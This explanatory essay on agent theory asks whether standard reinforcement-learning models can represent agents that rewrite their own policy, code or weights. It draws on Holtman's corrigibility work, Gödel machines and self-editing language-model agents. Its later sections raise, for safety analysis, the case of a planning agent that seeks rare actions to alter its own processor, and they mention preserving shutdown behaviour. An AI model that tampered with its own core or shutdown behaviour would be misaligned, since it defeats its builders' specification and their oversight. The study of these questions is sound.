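# Can standard agent models represent an agent that changes its own policy?

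## What does a standard agent model hold fixed?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a fruit-picking robot, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from a numerical score called reward, has a standard model of agents. This model splits the world into the agent and its environment, and describes the agent by a *policy*, the function that gives the agent's next action from what it has observed. The agent's actions change the environment, but no action in the model affects the policy, so the policy stays fixed.

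A robot's program runs on a computer inside the robot, and the robot's arm may well be able to reach that computer. A software agent may have write access to its own code. *Self-modification* occurs when an agent's actions change how it chooses later actions. Researchers disagree about whether the fixed policy in standard models is a false description of such agents or a requirement that their builders must meet. Judging this requires knowing exactly what the models fix.

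### The Markov decision process

The most common model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present action, and not on anything earlier. The researcher Koen Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), writes an MDP as a list of five items, (S, A, P, R, γ):

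- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function, which scores each step by the state before it and the state after it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ times its face value.

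Suppose a robot picks apples in an orchard with two rows of trees. The states are "near row" and "far row", and the actions are "pick" and "walk". Picking yields one apple per step in the near row and two in the far row. Walking takes the robot to the other row and yields nothing that step. The reward is the number of apples picked, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

That is a complete MDP, but it does not determine whether the robot picks or walks. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that, strictly speaking, the list of items does not define an agent. The modeller has to add one as a separate function π from states to actions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, see this as part of a wider habit. The field has an agreed mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no agreed model of an agent, and it treats the agent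 mainly as a means of solving the MDP.

### Value and the optimal policy

Once there is a policy, one can score it. The value of a state under π, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. If the robot stays in the near row and always picks, it earns 1 per step, and the value is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

There is a quicker way to the same number. After one step the robot is back where it started, facing the same future, so V = 1 + 0.9 × V, which gives V = 10. The general form of this shortcut is the Bellman equation:

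V^π(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s, s′) + γ V^π(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands.

With two states and two actions there are only four policies, so one can list them all.

| In the near row | In the far row | Value from near row | Value from far row |
|---|---|---|---|
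| pick | pick | 10 | 20 |
| walk | pick | 18 | 20 |
| pick | walk | 10 | 9 |
| walk | walk | 0 | 0 |

The second policy is optimal because it does at least as well as every other policy from both starting points. It gives up an apple now for two apples per step later. If γ is below 0.5, however, the later gain is worth less than the apple given up, so a robot in the near row should stay there.

Larger problems have too many policies to list, so a second form of the Bellman equation replaces the list. It sets the value of a state equal to the value of the best action there, assuming the best choices afterwards. In the near row, picking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 and walking is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the robot should walk.

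Each row of the table is a policy that the robot follows for the whole run. The modeller or the agent's planning software compares the rows outside the run, and no action within the run moves the robot from one row to another. This restriction doesn't matter for solving an MDP because, as Abel and colleagues note, every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic (it involves no randomness) and stationary (it is the same function at every step). An agent that already has such a policy cannot gain by switching to another partway through the run, which may be part of why the standard theory has no notation for a switch.

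### Policies that read the whole history

An MDP policy sees only the current state, and it assumes that the state is there to see. If the orchard robot cannot tell by looking whether somebody has already stripped the far row, it has to remember what it found there last time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work with a more general model that drops the Markov assumption. Actions and percepts alternate. At step t the agent submits an action aₜ from a finite set 𝒜, and the environment answers with a percept eₜ from a finite set ℰ. The history before step t is the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A *history-based policy* is a function

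π : (𝒜 × ℰ)* → 𝒜,

where the star stands for sequences of any length. The empty sequence counts too, so the policy also supplies the first action.

The policy assigns an action to every possible history, however long. With two actions and two percepts, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories after ten steps. The same policy can act quite differently early and late in a run, so an agent can learn without changing its policy.

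Everitt and colleagues also generalise the reward. A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept contains a reward and u simply reads off the latest one. Two linked definitions then replace the Bellman equation above. If h is a history and a is an action taken after it,

Q^π(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ V^π(hae)] and V^π(h) = Q^π(hπ(h)),

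where E is the average over the percepts e that might come next, weighted by the agent's beliefs about the environment. Q is the value of taking a particular action now and following π afterwards. V is the value of following π straight away. Because no step can score more than 1, no run can score more than 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 that ceiling is 10, the value of earning the top score at every step.

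Using histories instead of states gives the policy far more information as input, but does not change the policy's place in the model. Everitt and colleagues point out that actions in this setup affect only the environment, and the agent observes their effects only through its percepts.

### Where the policy stands in the diagram

Holtman draws an MDP agent as a chain of nodes, with one for the state and one for the action at each time step. An arrow runs from each state Sₜ to the action Aₜ, because the agent acts on what it observes. Arrows from both Sₜ and Aₜ lead to the next state Sₜ₊₁. The label above each node shows the function that determines its value: the starting state for the first node, the transition function for every later state node, and the policy π for every action node.

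One can read the drawing as a recipe for a simulator. Write the starting state into the first node. Apply π to get the first action. Draw the next state at random from the transition probabilities, apply π again, and carry on down the chain. The probability of any particular run is then a product with two factors per step:

π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here π(a | s) is 1 if the policy picks a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The same π appears in every second factor. Holtman remarks that this repetition significantly constrains the agent's behaviour, even when the modeller specifies nothing else about π.

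The arrows out of an action node lead only to later states. No arrow can end at π, because π is an input that the modeller sets before the run begins, not a node. The transition function P is also set in advance, but this limits the model only mildly. If the ground in the orchard turns to mud as the robot drives over it, the modeller can add the condition of the ground to the state and leave P unchanged. The standard diagram has no such variable for the program that picks the actions.

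The definition of the optimal policy uses the same device. Holtman copies the diagram, writes the same trial function π′ above every action node, and calculates the expected discounted reward. The optimal policy is the trial function with the highest result. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical, so a real agent would settle for a function that does reasonably well.

### The compute core and the boundary

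In a physical machine, the *compute core* carries out the policy π. The core is the hardware and software between an agent's sensor inputs and its action outputs. Holtman reads the arrows into an action node as sensor signals and the arrows out of it as commands to actuators, the motors and other devices with which the agent acts. In Holtman's 2020 definition of a learning agent, the core contains memory, processors and an input/output system. At each step, the core receives the current signals, computes a possibly empty set of actuator commands and sends them out. The environment then moves to its next state.

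By this convention, the sensors and actuators belong to the environment, although most people would call a robot's arm part of the robot. This is useful because actions can change the state of the environment, so the model can represent a robot that knocks its own camera out of line, loses an arm or bolts on a second one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) goes further and defines an action as any set of commands that the agent could send to any actuator that might ever exist. Commands to actuators that are not present have no effect.

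The model treats the core differently. Suppose the robot's arm crushes its own processor. A modeller can add a "processor crushed" state, but π is a function on all states, so it assigns an action to that state too, and the modelled robot keeps choosing actions.

The *agent-environment boundary* is the line a model draws between the policy and everything that actions can affect. It need not follow the robot's casing. Modellers usually treat whatever the agent cannot set at will as part of the environment, including the motors, the sensors and even the calculation of the reward. There is no single correct place for the boundary. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the same problem can have different optimal value functions depending on whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. For example, a program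 in the robot might shrink each camera image to a thumbnail before the policy reads it. If the program belongs to the environment, the value function assigns one number to each thumbnail. If it belongs to the agent, the function assigns one number to each full image, so two images that shrink to the same thumbnail may have different values. Abel and colleagues list the boundary among the questions that the field's basic mathematical language mostly cannot address. In the standard model, moving the boundary changes how much counts as part of the agent, but something still remains on the agent's side.

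### What the convention buys

The theory assumes that the policy π stays the same for the whole run. Each policy therefore has exactly one value in each state, and "the best policy" has a definite meaning. The Bellman equation also depends on this assumption, because the term V^π(s′) on its right-hand side is the value of arriving in s′ for an agent that will still be following π when it gets there. In the orchard, the far row is worth 20 to a robot that will pick there. If the trip also scrambled the robot's program, so that it walked back and forth forever, the far row would be worth 0, and the calculation that recommended the trip, 0.9 × 20 = 18, would have used the wrong number.

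The other benefit is that a theorem proved for every S and every P holds in every environment the model can express, because S and P describe everything outside the compute core. Holtman compares this with bridge building. A bridge designer has to start by estimating the wind, traffic and earthquakes that the bridge will meet, and those estimates may be wrong. Holtman proves certain safety properties of an agent for all possible S and P, so they hold for whichever S and P most closely resemble the agent's real surroundings, and nobody has to know what those are. This generality does not extend to the compute core, including the software that runs on it, because it is the one part of Holtman's learning agent that S and P do not describe.

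### The "Platonic" core

In a corrigibility paper first released in 2019, Holtman calls a reward function "Platonic" when it lies outside the model's changing universe, where nothing can corrupt it. The word alludes to Plato's forms, which are perfect and do not decay.

Where a model places the reward function affects what it predicts. An optimal agent with a Platonic reward function uses no resources to protect that function, however intelligent the agent is, because nothing in its universe can threaten the function and defending it would be a waste. Holtman thinks this has misled people. A 2015 analysis concluded that an agent with a shutdown button had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour, and Holtman attributes that conclusion partly to the analysis's Platonic model.

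Holtman's remedy in that paper was to move the reward function into the world state, where actions and accidents can alter it, while leaving the rest of the agent's computational machinery on the Platonic outside. In the later paper on improving the utility function, from July 2020, Holtman applies the word "Platonic" to the whole compute core. The modelled core is a mathematical construct outside the part of the model that changes, so it cannot wear out or break. A real core that loses power, or is damaged or corrupted, will stop behaving like the Platonic one.

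## What counts as a change of policy?

A fruit-picking robot may learn which row has more apples, rewrite some of its own code, or damage its own processor with its arm. People call all of these "self-modification". *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the word broadly, for any change an agent makes to the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, sort such changes by the part of the learner they affect: its update rules, the range of functions it can represent, its internal wiring, its hardware and memory, or the filter that approves further changes.

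Whether the policy has changed depends on whether a single function from histories to actions still describes everything the agent does. Neither scheme is enough to determine this.

### Learning

Q-learning is a standard learning algorithm. It keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and it usually takes the action with the highest entry. After each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

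Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state s′. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. As the table changes, so does the action the agent takes in a given state. Everitt and colleagues point out that both algorithms still follow one history-based policy throughout, although it is natural to call the change in their map from states to actions a change of policy.

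One can check this by hand on a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each pull pays 1 or 0. There is only one state, and with γ = 0 the rule simply moves the estimate for the pulled lever towards the payout. Suppose that α is ½, so the estimate moves halfway, and that both estimates start at 0.5. The agent pulls the lever with the higher estimate, or the left one if they are equal. A run might go like this:

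| Pull | Left estimate | Right estimate | Lever pulled | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | left | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | right | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 | right | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | left | |

With one state, the state-to-action map only specifies a lever, and it changes from left to right and back again. But before the first pull, we can also write down which lever the rule prescribes after each possible history. Let L0 stand for a pull of the left lever that paid nothing, R1 for a pull of the right lever that paid 1, and so on.

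| History so far | Left estimate | Right estimate | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | left |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | right |
| L1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | left |
| L0 R0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | left |
| L0 R1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | right |
| L1 L0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | right |
| L1 L1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | left |

The list continues for longer histories, and no payout changes any row. In the run above, the payouts only determined which row applied next. The estimates are a compact summary of the history. A machine that kept no estimates and looked up each history in this list instead would pull the same levers.

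Holtman represents the same idea in a diagram. The learning agent's policy is π(o, s), where s is the current state of the environment and o is an observational record. After each step the agent adds the old state, the action and the new state to the record. A learning function 𝓛 turns the record into a planning model, L = 𝓛(o), which predicts the results of actions. The agent works out the best policy for a world that behaves as L predicts, and takes the action that this policy gives for s. As the record grows, L and the plan may change, but the outer function π is the same above every action node. For the bandit, o would be the list of pulls and payouts. An MDP policy depends only on s, so in that notation learning looks like a change of policy.

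Even agents that never finish learning can be described without any change of policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of such agents. It defines an agent as a history-based policy, here one that gives probabilities over actions. It describes learning using a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and a learning rule that picks one member of the basis after each history. For the bandit agent, the basis could be "always left" and "always right", with a learning rule that compares the two estimates.

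They then prove that this description fits every agent in every environment, and that for each agent there are infinitely many suitable bases that do not contain the agent itself. Even an agent that always pulls left can be described as switching at every pull between two base agents, one that pulls left on odd-numbered pulls and right on even-numbered ones, and another that does the reverse. "Switching between policies" is therefore a way of describing any agent and does not pick out a special class.

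In this theory, a continual learner is an agent that never settles on one member of the basis. For example, Abel and colleagues describe an environment that contains several MDPs and switches to another with probability 0.001 at each step, without any signal to the agent. Each MDP has its own optimal policy, so an agent that settled on one policy would do badly after the next switch. The best agents keep adjusting forever, but each is still a single history-based policy.

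### Software that rewrites itself

Suppose a programmer builds the bandit agent differently. The program contains the instruction "pull left" and a routine that changes "left" to "right", or the reverse, whenever the payouts so far favour the other lever. In the run above, this program rewrites its own source code twice. Yet it pulls the same levers as the original agent, and the same list of histories and pulls describes it. The only difference is that it stores the result of learning in its code instead of in a table of numbers.

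The point holds for any program on intact hardware. Let s₁ be the entire contents of the computer's memory and registers at the start, including the program, and let xₜ be the input during cycle t. The circuits determine the contents at the next cycle:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ).

The code is part of sₜ, so it can change from cycle to cycle, but nothing in the code can change F. Substituting repeatedly gives s₂ = F(s₁, x₁), then s₃ = F(F(s₁, x₁), x₂), and so on, so the contents at any time depend only on s₁ and the inputs so far. The output is part of the contents, so once s₁ is fixed, the output is a function of the inputs so far. That function is the machine's history-based policy, and the builders settle it when they load the first program, whether or not they can foresee what it will do. If the computer also has a source of random numbers that is unconnected with events outside, the function gives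 probabilities instead of definite outputs.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an extreme case. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. Using axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and a utility function, such as the expected sum of future rewards, the second program looks for a proof that running a certain rewriting program now would yield higher utility than continuing with the present code. Once it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

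Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in a limited sense, provided the axioms are consistent. "Carrying on with the present code" includes every rewrite that the search might find later, so a proof that rewriting now is better than carrying on also shows that it is better than waiting for another rewrite. The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove, so the machine has to pass over any improvement whose benefit does not follow from its axioms or whose proof would take too much time or memory.

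The argument about F still applies however much of itself such a machine rewrites. Schmidhuber describes the transition function as "hardwired", and reserves the clock and the input variable for the hardware. One of the questions he answers at the end of the paper assumes that the software "can produce only computable mappings from input sequences to output sequences". The argument stops applying if the machine alters its hardware, and Schmidhuber sees no reason why a machine should not do so. A machine with a lifetime of a hundred years might find a proof that it should spend ten of them building a faster computer.

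Everitt and colleagues nevertheless give the Gödel machine as an example of an agent that changes its policy, because a new version of its source code makes it follow a different policy from the original. In their formal model, an action consists of something the agent does to the world and a choice of policy for the next step, and the agent at any moment is the code running at that moment. By this definition, the self-rewriting bandit program changes its policy twice in five pulls, whereas it never changes its policy if the agent is the whole computer and only lever pulls count as actions.

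Treating the machine as one function is enough to predict its outputs. A designer who wants to know whether an agent will keep its present goals needs the finer count, because a single function from inputs to outputs does not show when code that pursues one goal is replaced by code that pursues another. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the finer count for harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model. Its agents handle users' tasks and also propose modifications to themselves based on past failures. Each update produces a different agent, which then generates the next modifications.

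*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions have no answer until somebody chooses a frame of reference. Consider a policy that gives a different action for each input. An observer can call it adaptive, because its output varies with its input, or fixed, because it always gives the same output for the same input. The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work. The bandit program is a small example in its favour, because two observers could agree on every line of its code and every pull it makes, and still disagree about whether its policy changed.

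A machine's changes to itself can do harm even if it has one policy throughout. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that a learner that switches between update rules remains "a single history-dependent learning procedure", but they show that other self-changes can destroy its ability to learn. In their example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score on the examples it has. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 points. If the learner keeps raising the degree, it can eventually fit any finite set of examples, even randomly labelled ones, so its success on them no longer indicates how well it will do on new ones. They prove that the standard guarantees of learning theory survive if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the learner could turn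 itself into. Their proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap.

### Physical alteration

The argument about software depends on the circuits continuing to work as built. Everitt and colleagues also mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An exact test shows whether a history-based policy can still describe such a machine.

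In the standard model's product for the probability of a run, the policy's factor at each step is π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far. The state of the world, sₜ, appears only in the environment's factors. Somebody who already knows the history therefore cannot predict the action any better by learning the state as well:

P(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ) = P(aₜ | hₜ) = π(aₜ | hₜ).

Given the history, the action is statistically independent of the state, where "state" means the state of everything outside the compute core. Conversely, if P(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ) is the same for every state that could accompany a given history, then P(aₜ | hₜ) is a history-based policy that describes the machine exactly.

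*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) uses this condition for another purpose, to decide when an agent can safely learn from recordings of somebody else's behaviour. In its example, a door has two buttons and a light. Button A opens the door when the light is red, which is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. The light's colour does not help predict which button a colour-blind person will press, but it may help a great deal if the person can see the colour. A colour-blind learner watching someone who can see it is watching choices that may depend on something missing from the learner's own history.

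Damage to its core can put a robot in the same position as the person who sees the light. Suppose the bandit robot has pulled the left lever once and won nothing, so its program calls for the right lever next. Before pulling it, the robot opens its own case. Half the time its tool slips, cracks the battery and shorts the processor, which can then only output "pull left". No sensor registers the slip. The robot then pulls left if the battery cracked and right if it didn't, but its history is the same in both cases, so no deterministic function of the history can give both results.

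A random policy that pulls each lever with probability ½ matches how often the robots pull each lever but misrepresents why they do. Suppose that the half of the robots with cracked batteries pull left and stop working within the hour, while the rest pull right and carry on. The model treats the choice of lever as independent of the battery, so it can fit these facts only if pulling left makes a robot stop. But if an engineer forced all the robots to pull left, half of them would still carry on. In the notation that Gasse and colleagues use, the probability of stopping is 1 given "left" but ½ given "do(left)", where "do" means that somebody sets the action from outside. They describe a similar mistake in self-driving cars. Human drivers brake for a pedestrian whom the car's narrower camera cannot yet see, so a naive model trained on the recordings would treat braking as the cause of the pedestrian's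 appearance.

Opening the case does not always break the condition. If the tool slipped in the same way every time after a given history, the robot's later pulls would still be a function of its history, though not the one its builders chose. The test shows only whether some policy describes the machine.

The result also depends on what the modeller counts as a percept. The humanoid robot's patch comes from a file on the terminal. If the port is a sensor, the file is part of the robot's history, and the robot is like a program that rewrites itself in response to an input. If the port is not a sensor, the robot's later actions depend on a file that is missing from its history, so it fails the test. The modeller could also make the rover pass by counting the rock's blow to the circuit board as a percept. But the resulting policy would describe how circuits break, and it is hard to see how a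 designer could write it down in advance. Defining percepts this broadly protects the claim that every machine has a fixed policy from counterexamples, but the claim then tells a designer very little.

### Language-model agents

Many current AI agents consist of a language model surrounded by ordinary software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this arrangement "Cartesian agency", after Descartes's division between mind and body. The model produces text, such as plans and requests to use a tool, and the surrounding software, or runtime, acts on it. The runtime also assembles the model's prompt, stores memories, enforces permissions, and determines when the agent retries or stops. The model has access to any of this only as far as the runtime writes it into the prompt.

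The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often stay the same while the agent works. If the agent is only the model, its policy is a function from the text in its prompt to probabilities for the text that follows. A file of notes that the model edits is then part of the environment, and the notes are a percept when the runtime copies them into a later prompt. Editing the notes doesn't change this policy.

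If the agent is instead the model together with its runtime, the notes file is inside the compute core. As long as the file changes only through the system's processing of its inputs, the argument about self-rewriting software applies, and the whole system has one policy. If another program edits the file directly, the agent's outputs depend on something that never passed through its inputs, and the independence test can fail even though no one has altered the hardware. The test can also fail if the agent uses a tool to replace part of its runtime with code from a disk that the agent has never read.

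Fixing a model's weights does little to guarantee that the agent as a whole will behave consistently. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the wording of prompts, the format of stored memories and the rules for stopping and retrying. Developers are also training models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, which moves the choice of tools and the decision to stop from the runtime into the weights.

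Several research systems now let coding agents edit their own runtime while the model stays the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) organises this as a search through a family tree of agents. The root is a coding agent written by humans. At each step, the search program either has one agent modify its own code, adding the modified version to the tree as its child, or tests one agent on one more programming task. With the settings used in the experiments, 800 tests allow a tree of roughly 55 agents.

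The main difficulty is choosing which agent to modify next. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, rely on each agent's own test results. But an agent that programs well may not be good at producing better agents, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 8 and 9 out of 10, the family scores 21 out of 30, or 0.7. The search favours high-scoring families but chooses partly at random. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper proves that perfect knowledge of a family's prospects would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources, so it leaves out much of what made Schmidhuber's original problem hard.

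On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the family score correlated at 0.78 with the best result among an agent's descendants. The two earlier systems' measures correlated at 0.29 and 0.44. The starting agent solved 40% of these tasks. After 800 tests, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the search took 517 hours of processor time instead of 1,231. The difference in accuracy is two tasks, so the reduction in processor time is the more convincing result.

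A longer search on all 500 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini throughout, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. This suggests that the edits improved the agent's general approach to programming rather than merely fitting it to the test.

On the finer count, each child in the tree has a new policy. But an edit produces a modified copy rather than overwriting the parent, which stays in the archive, where the search program can test it or use it to produce another child. The researchers wrote the search program, and the agents do not edit it. The search program and the language model together form one fixed procedure, as long as the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the agents run, keeps the agents away from the program's files. Wang, Piękos and colleagues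 describe the model's weights as "fixed hardware" in the current system. They propose letting later versions edit the weights too, and agents in the same tree could then use different models.

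## Is the fixed policy a false description or a requirement on the machine?

Some agents now edit the weights of their own language model. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 27 billion weights that carries out household tasks, such as taking an alarm clock to a lamp, in a text simulation of a home. Between stretches of work it reviews its own record. In one review it found that 1,366 of the 4,418 steps in its practice episodes had produced no action, because the model was still reasoning when its reply reached the length limit. It traced this habit to a pattern in the network's internal activity and rewrote one block of weights to weaken that pattern. On tasks not used in these reviews, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the unedited one.

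If the policy is the function that the weights compute, the standard model has no place for such an action. This is a recent case of an older criticism, which one can set out in premises:

1. An agent's compute core is a physical object.
2. The agent's actions can change physical objects, possibly including its own core.
3. Some changes to the core change which action it outputs after a given history.
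4. In the standard model, no action can change which action follows a given history.

Therefore the model leaves out something that can happen.

Everitt and colleagues make most of this argument. They call it unrealistic to assume that actions affect only the environment when the agent is part of that environment, and they expect an agent to become more likely to find a way to access its own code as its general intelligence grows. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same problem in AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised as a standard of general intelligence. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not expect to be part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, also use this problem as a starting point for their survey of what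 a theory of agents inside their own environment would need.

Nobody is likely to dispute the first two premises for a robot with an arm. The third depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment. A program that rewrites itself on intact hardware still follows one history-based policy if the whole computer counts as the agent, and so does the household agent if its editing sessions count as part of its policy. But the critics need only one case in which no single policy fits, and the robot that might crack its own battery while opening its case is one, so their argument is sound for machines of that kind.

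Its conclusion is modest, however, because every model leaves something out. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a physical core, but its wheels and brushes cannot reach its memory, so somebody designing its route across the floor can safely treat the program as fixed. To show that the standard model is defective, the critics have to show that the omission makes the model fail at something people use it for.

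### Theory and specification

Holtman (2021), in the forum series *Counterfactual Planning*, accepts the argument but denies that it counts against every use of the model. Holtman writes that the standard model is "obviously flawed" as a theory of how an agent fits into the real world, since a real agent might modify its own core. But one can also read the model as a specification, which requires the agent's builders to ensure that the policy inside the core stays unmodified.

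Holtman explains the difference with a dice game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. The model gives each face of each die a probability of 1/6 and sets the score equal to the sum, so the probability of throwing two ones and scoring 12 is 1/6 × 1/6 × 0 = 0. Suppose an observer sees exactly this result. If the model is a theory of what happens at the table, it is false, and the observer should look for a better one, perhaps that the players treat a double one as a double six. If the model is a statement of the rules, nothing is wrong with it, and the player has added wrongly or cheated.

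The equations are the same whether the model is read as a theory or as a specification. When the model doesn't match the world, people correct the model if they read it as a theory, and the player if they read it as a specification.

Faults are harder to establish when probabilities are involved. The rules don't exclude the red die showing a six twenty times in a row, but the chance of this with a fair die is about one in 3.7 quadrillion, so the other players would be right to examine the die. When an agent's specified policy gives one definite action for each history, a single wrong output shows that the core is faulty. But many learning agents also take occasional random actions to explore, and an inspector can check those only by counting how often each action occurs over many trials.

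A specification also needs somebody who can enforce it. It makes sense to specify what a compute core must do because people build it, but the orchard where a fruit-picking robot works will behave the same way regardless of any specification. A single diagram of an agent and its environment can therefore contain a requirement on the policy and a theory about everything else.

Holtman's reply also does not cover the agent models that economists and psychologists use to describe people, because nobody builds people to a specification. If such a model treats a person's way of deciding as fixed when it is not, the model is wrong. Holtman's posts are meant to help people design artificial agents with certain safety properties, not to model people or organisations.

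### What the specification fixes

The "factual planning agent" in Holtman's longer paper shows what such a requirement looks like in full. It is the agent that learns a planning model L from its observational record o and plans with it. At each step the core constructs what Holtman calls a planning world, an imaginary future that starts in the current state s, changes in the way that L predicts and earns reward according to the reward function R. The core then outputs the action that π*ₚ, the optimal policy for this imaginary world, gives for s:

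π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), where p is the planning world built from s, L and R.

The same specification can require different outputs for different records. Suppose the orchard robot is in the near row, where each pick yields one apple. If its record shows two apples for every pick in the far row, L predicts that picks there will keep yielding two, and the specified output is "walk". If the record shows that somebody has stripped the far row, L predicts no apples there, and the specified output is "pick".

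If a modeller fills in every part of the definition, including how the real orchard behaves, the result is a program that simulates the robot and the orchard together. If the modeller leaves the orchard's starting state and behaviour open, the definition specifies only the core. It fixes which signals the core must send in response to those it receives, wherever the robot is. An inspector could test this on a bench by feeding records and states into the core and comparing its outputs with the required ones. A core that outputs "pick" after the first record above is faulty, whether a programmer made a mistake or the robot's arm hit the circuit board.

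The specification covers only the core's inputs and outputs, so it allows changes inside the core that keep the same output for each input. Everitt and colleagues mention modifications that make an agent compute faster while its behaviour stays essentially the same. A robot that rewrote its planning code in this way would still comply.

The household agent's edit is different, because its purpose was to change the model's replies. If the specification were the function that the original weights compute, the edited agent would count as faulty even though it does its job better. Its designers can instead specify the editing procedure, in which case the rule for accepting edits has to stay fixed. Under that rule, the agent tests an edit against its unedited self on practice tasks, and the edit stays only if it also holds up on reserved tasks that the agent could not use during the session. The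 successful edit reduced the share of steps without an action by 6.3 percentage points on 256 reserved tasks. A smaller model, with 9 billion weights, edited itself without testing, and its edit failed on the reserved tasks. Fan and colleagues report that the 27-billion-weight agent kept one edit over four sessions and returned to its previous weights whenever an edit failed.

*SelfSearch* (2026) describes a coding agent with a similar arrangement. The agent may change anything in its own repository, including its instructions, its tools and how it organises a task. The software that records what the agent did and the software that grades the results are both outside the repository. The designers do not fix the policy in the agent's code, but they do fix the procedure around it, and the specification reading applies to that procedure.

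### The proof and the machine

A safety theorem about a specified agent establishes that, in every environment the model can express, the agent has some desirable property *if* the core outputs what π gives at every step. The proof does not help anyone satisfy that condition, so critics can object that Holtman has moved the risk from the theory to the engineering.

For accidental faults, engineers can calculate how reliable the core must be to meet the condition. Suppose the core acts ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. After a million steps, or about 28 hours, the probability that it has complied throughout is only 37%. For a 99% chance of compliance over a year, the failure rate must be below about one in 31 billion steps. Computers with good error correction can come close to such rates, and designers have long experience building them.

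Such calculations assume that failures are random and unrelated to what the agent is trying to do. An agent that plans can break this assumption. Perhaps only one sequence of arm movements in a billion would open the case and alter the processor. A robot that moved at random would almost never find that sequence, but one whose planning model predicted a large reward from altering the processor might choose it at the first opportunity. Reliability figures based on ordinary wear and tear are therefore a poor guide to a machine that searches for such rare actions, so the objection matters more for capable agents than for vacuum cleaners.

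In some orchards the builders cannot meet the specification, however carefully they work. Suppose the way to the far row leads through a pond and the robot's computer is not waterproof. The specification requires the output "walk" in the near row and "pick" in the far row. If the computer outputs "walk", the water disables it, and it can't output "pick" in the far row. If it outputs "pick" in the near row to stay dry, it violates the specification immediately. The theorem still holds in this orchard, as it does in every other, but its condition fails for any robot that starts in the near row and whose computer isn't waterproof.

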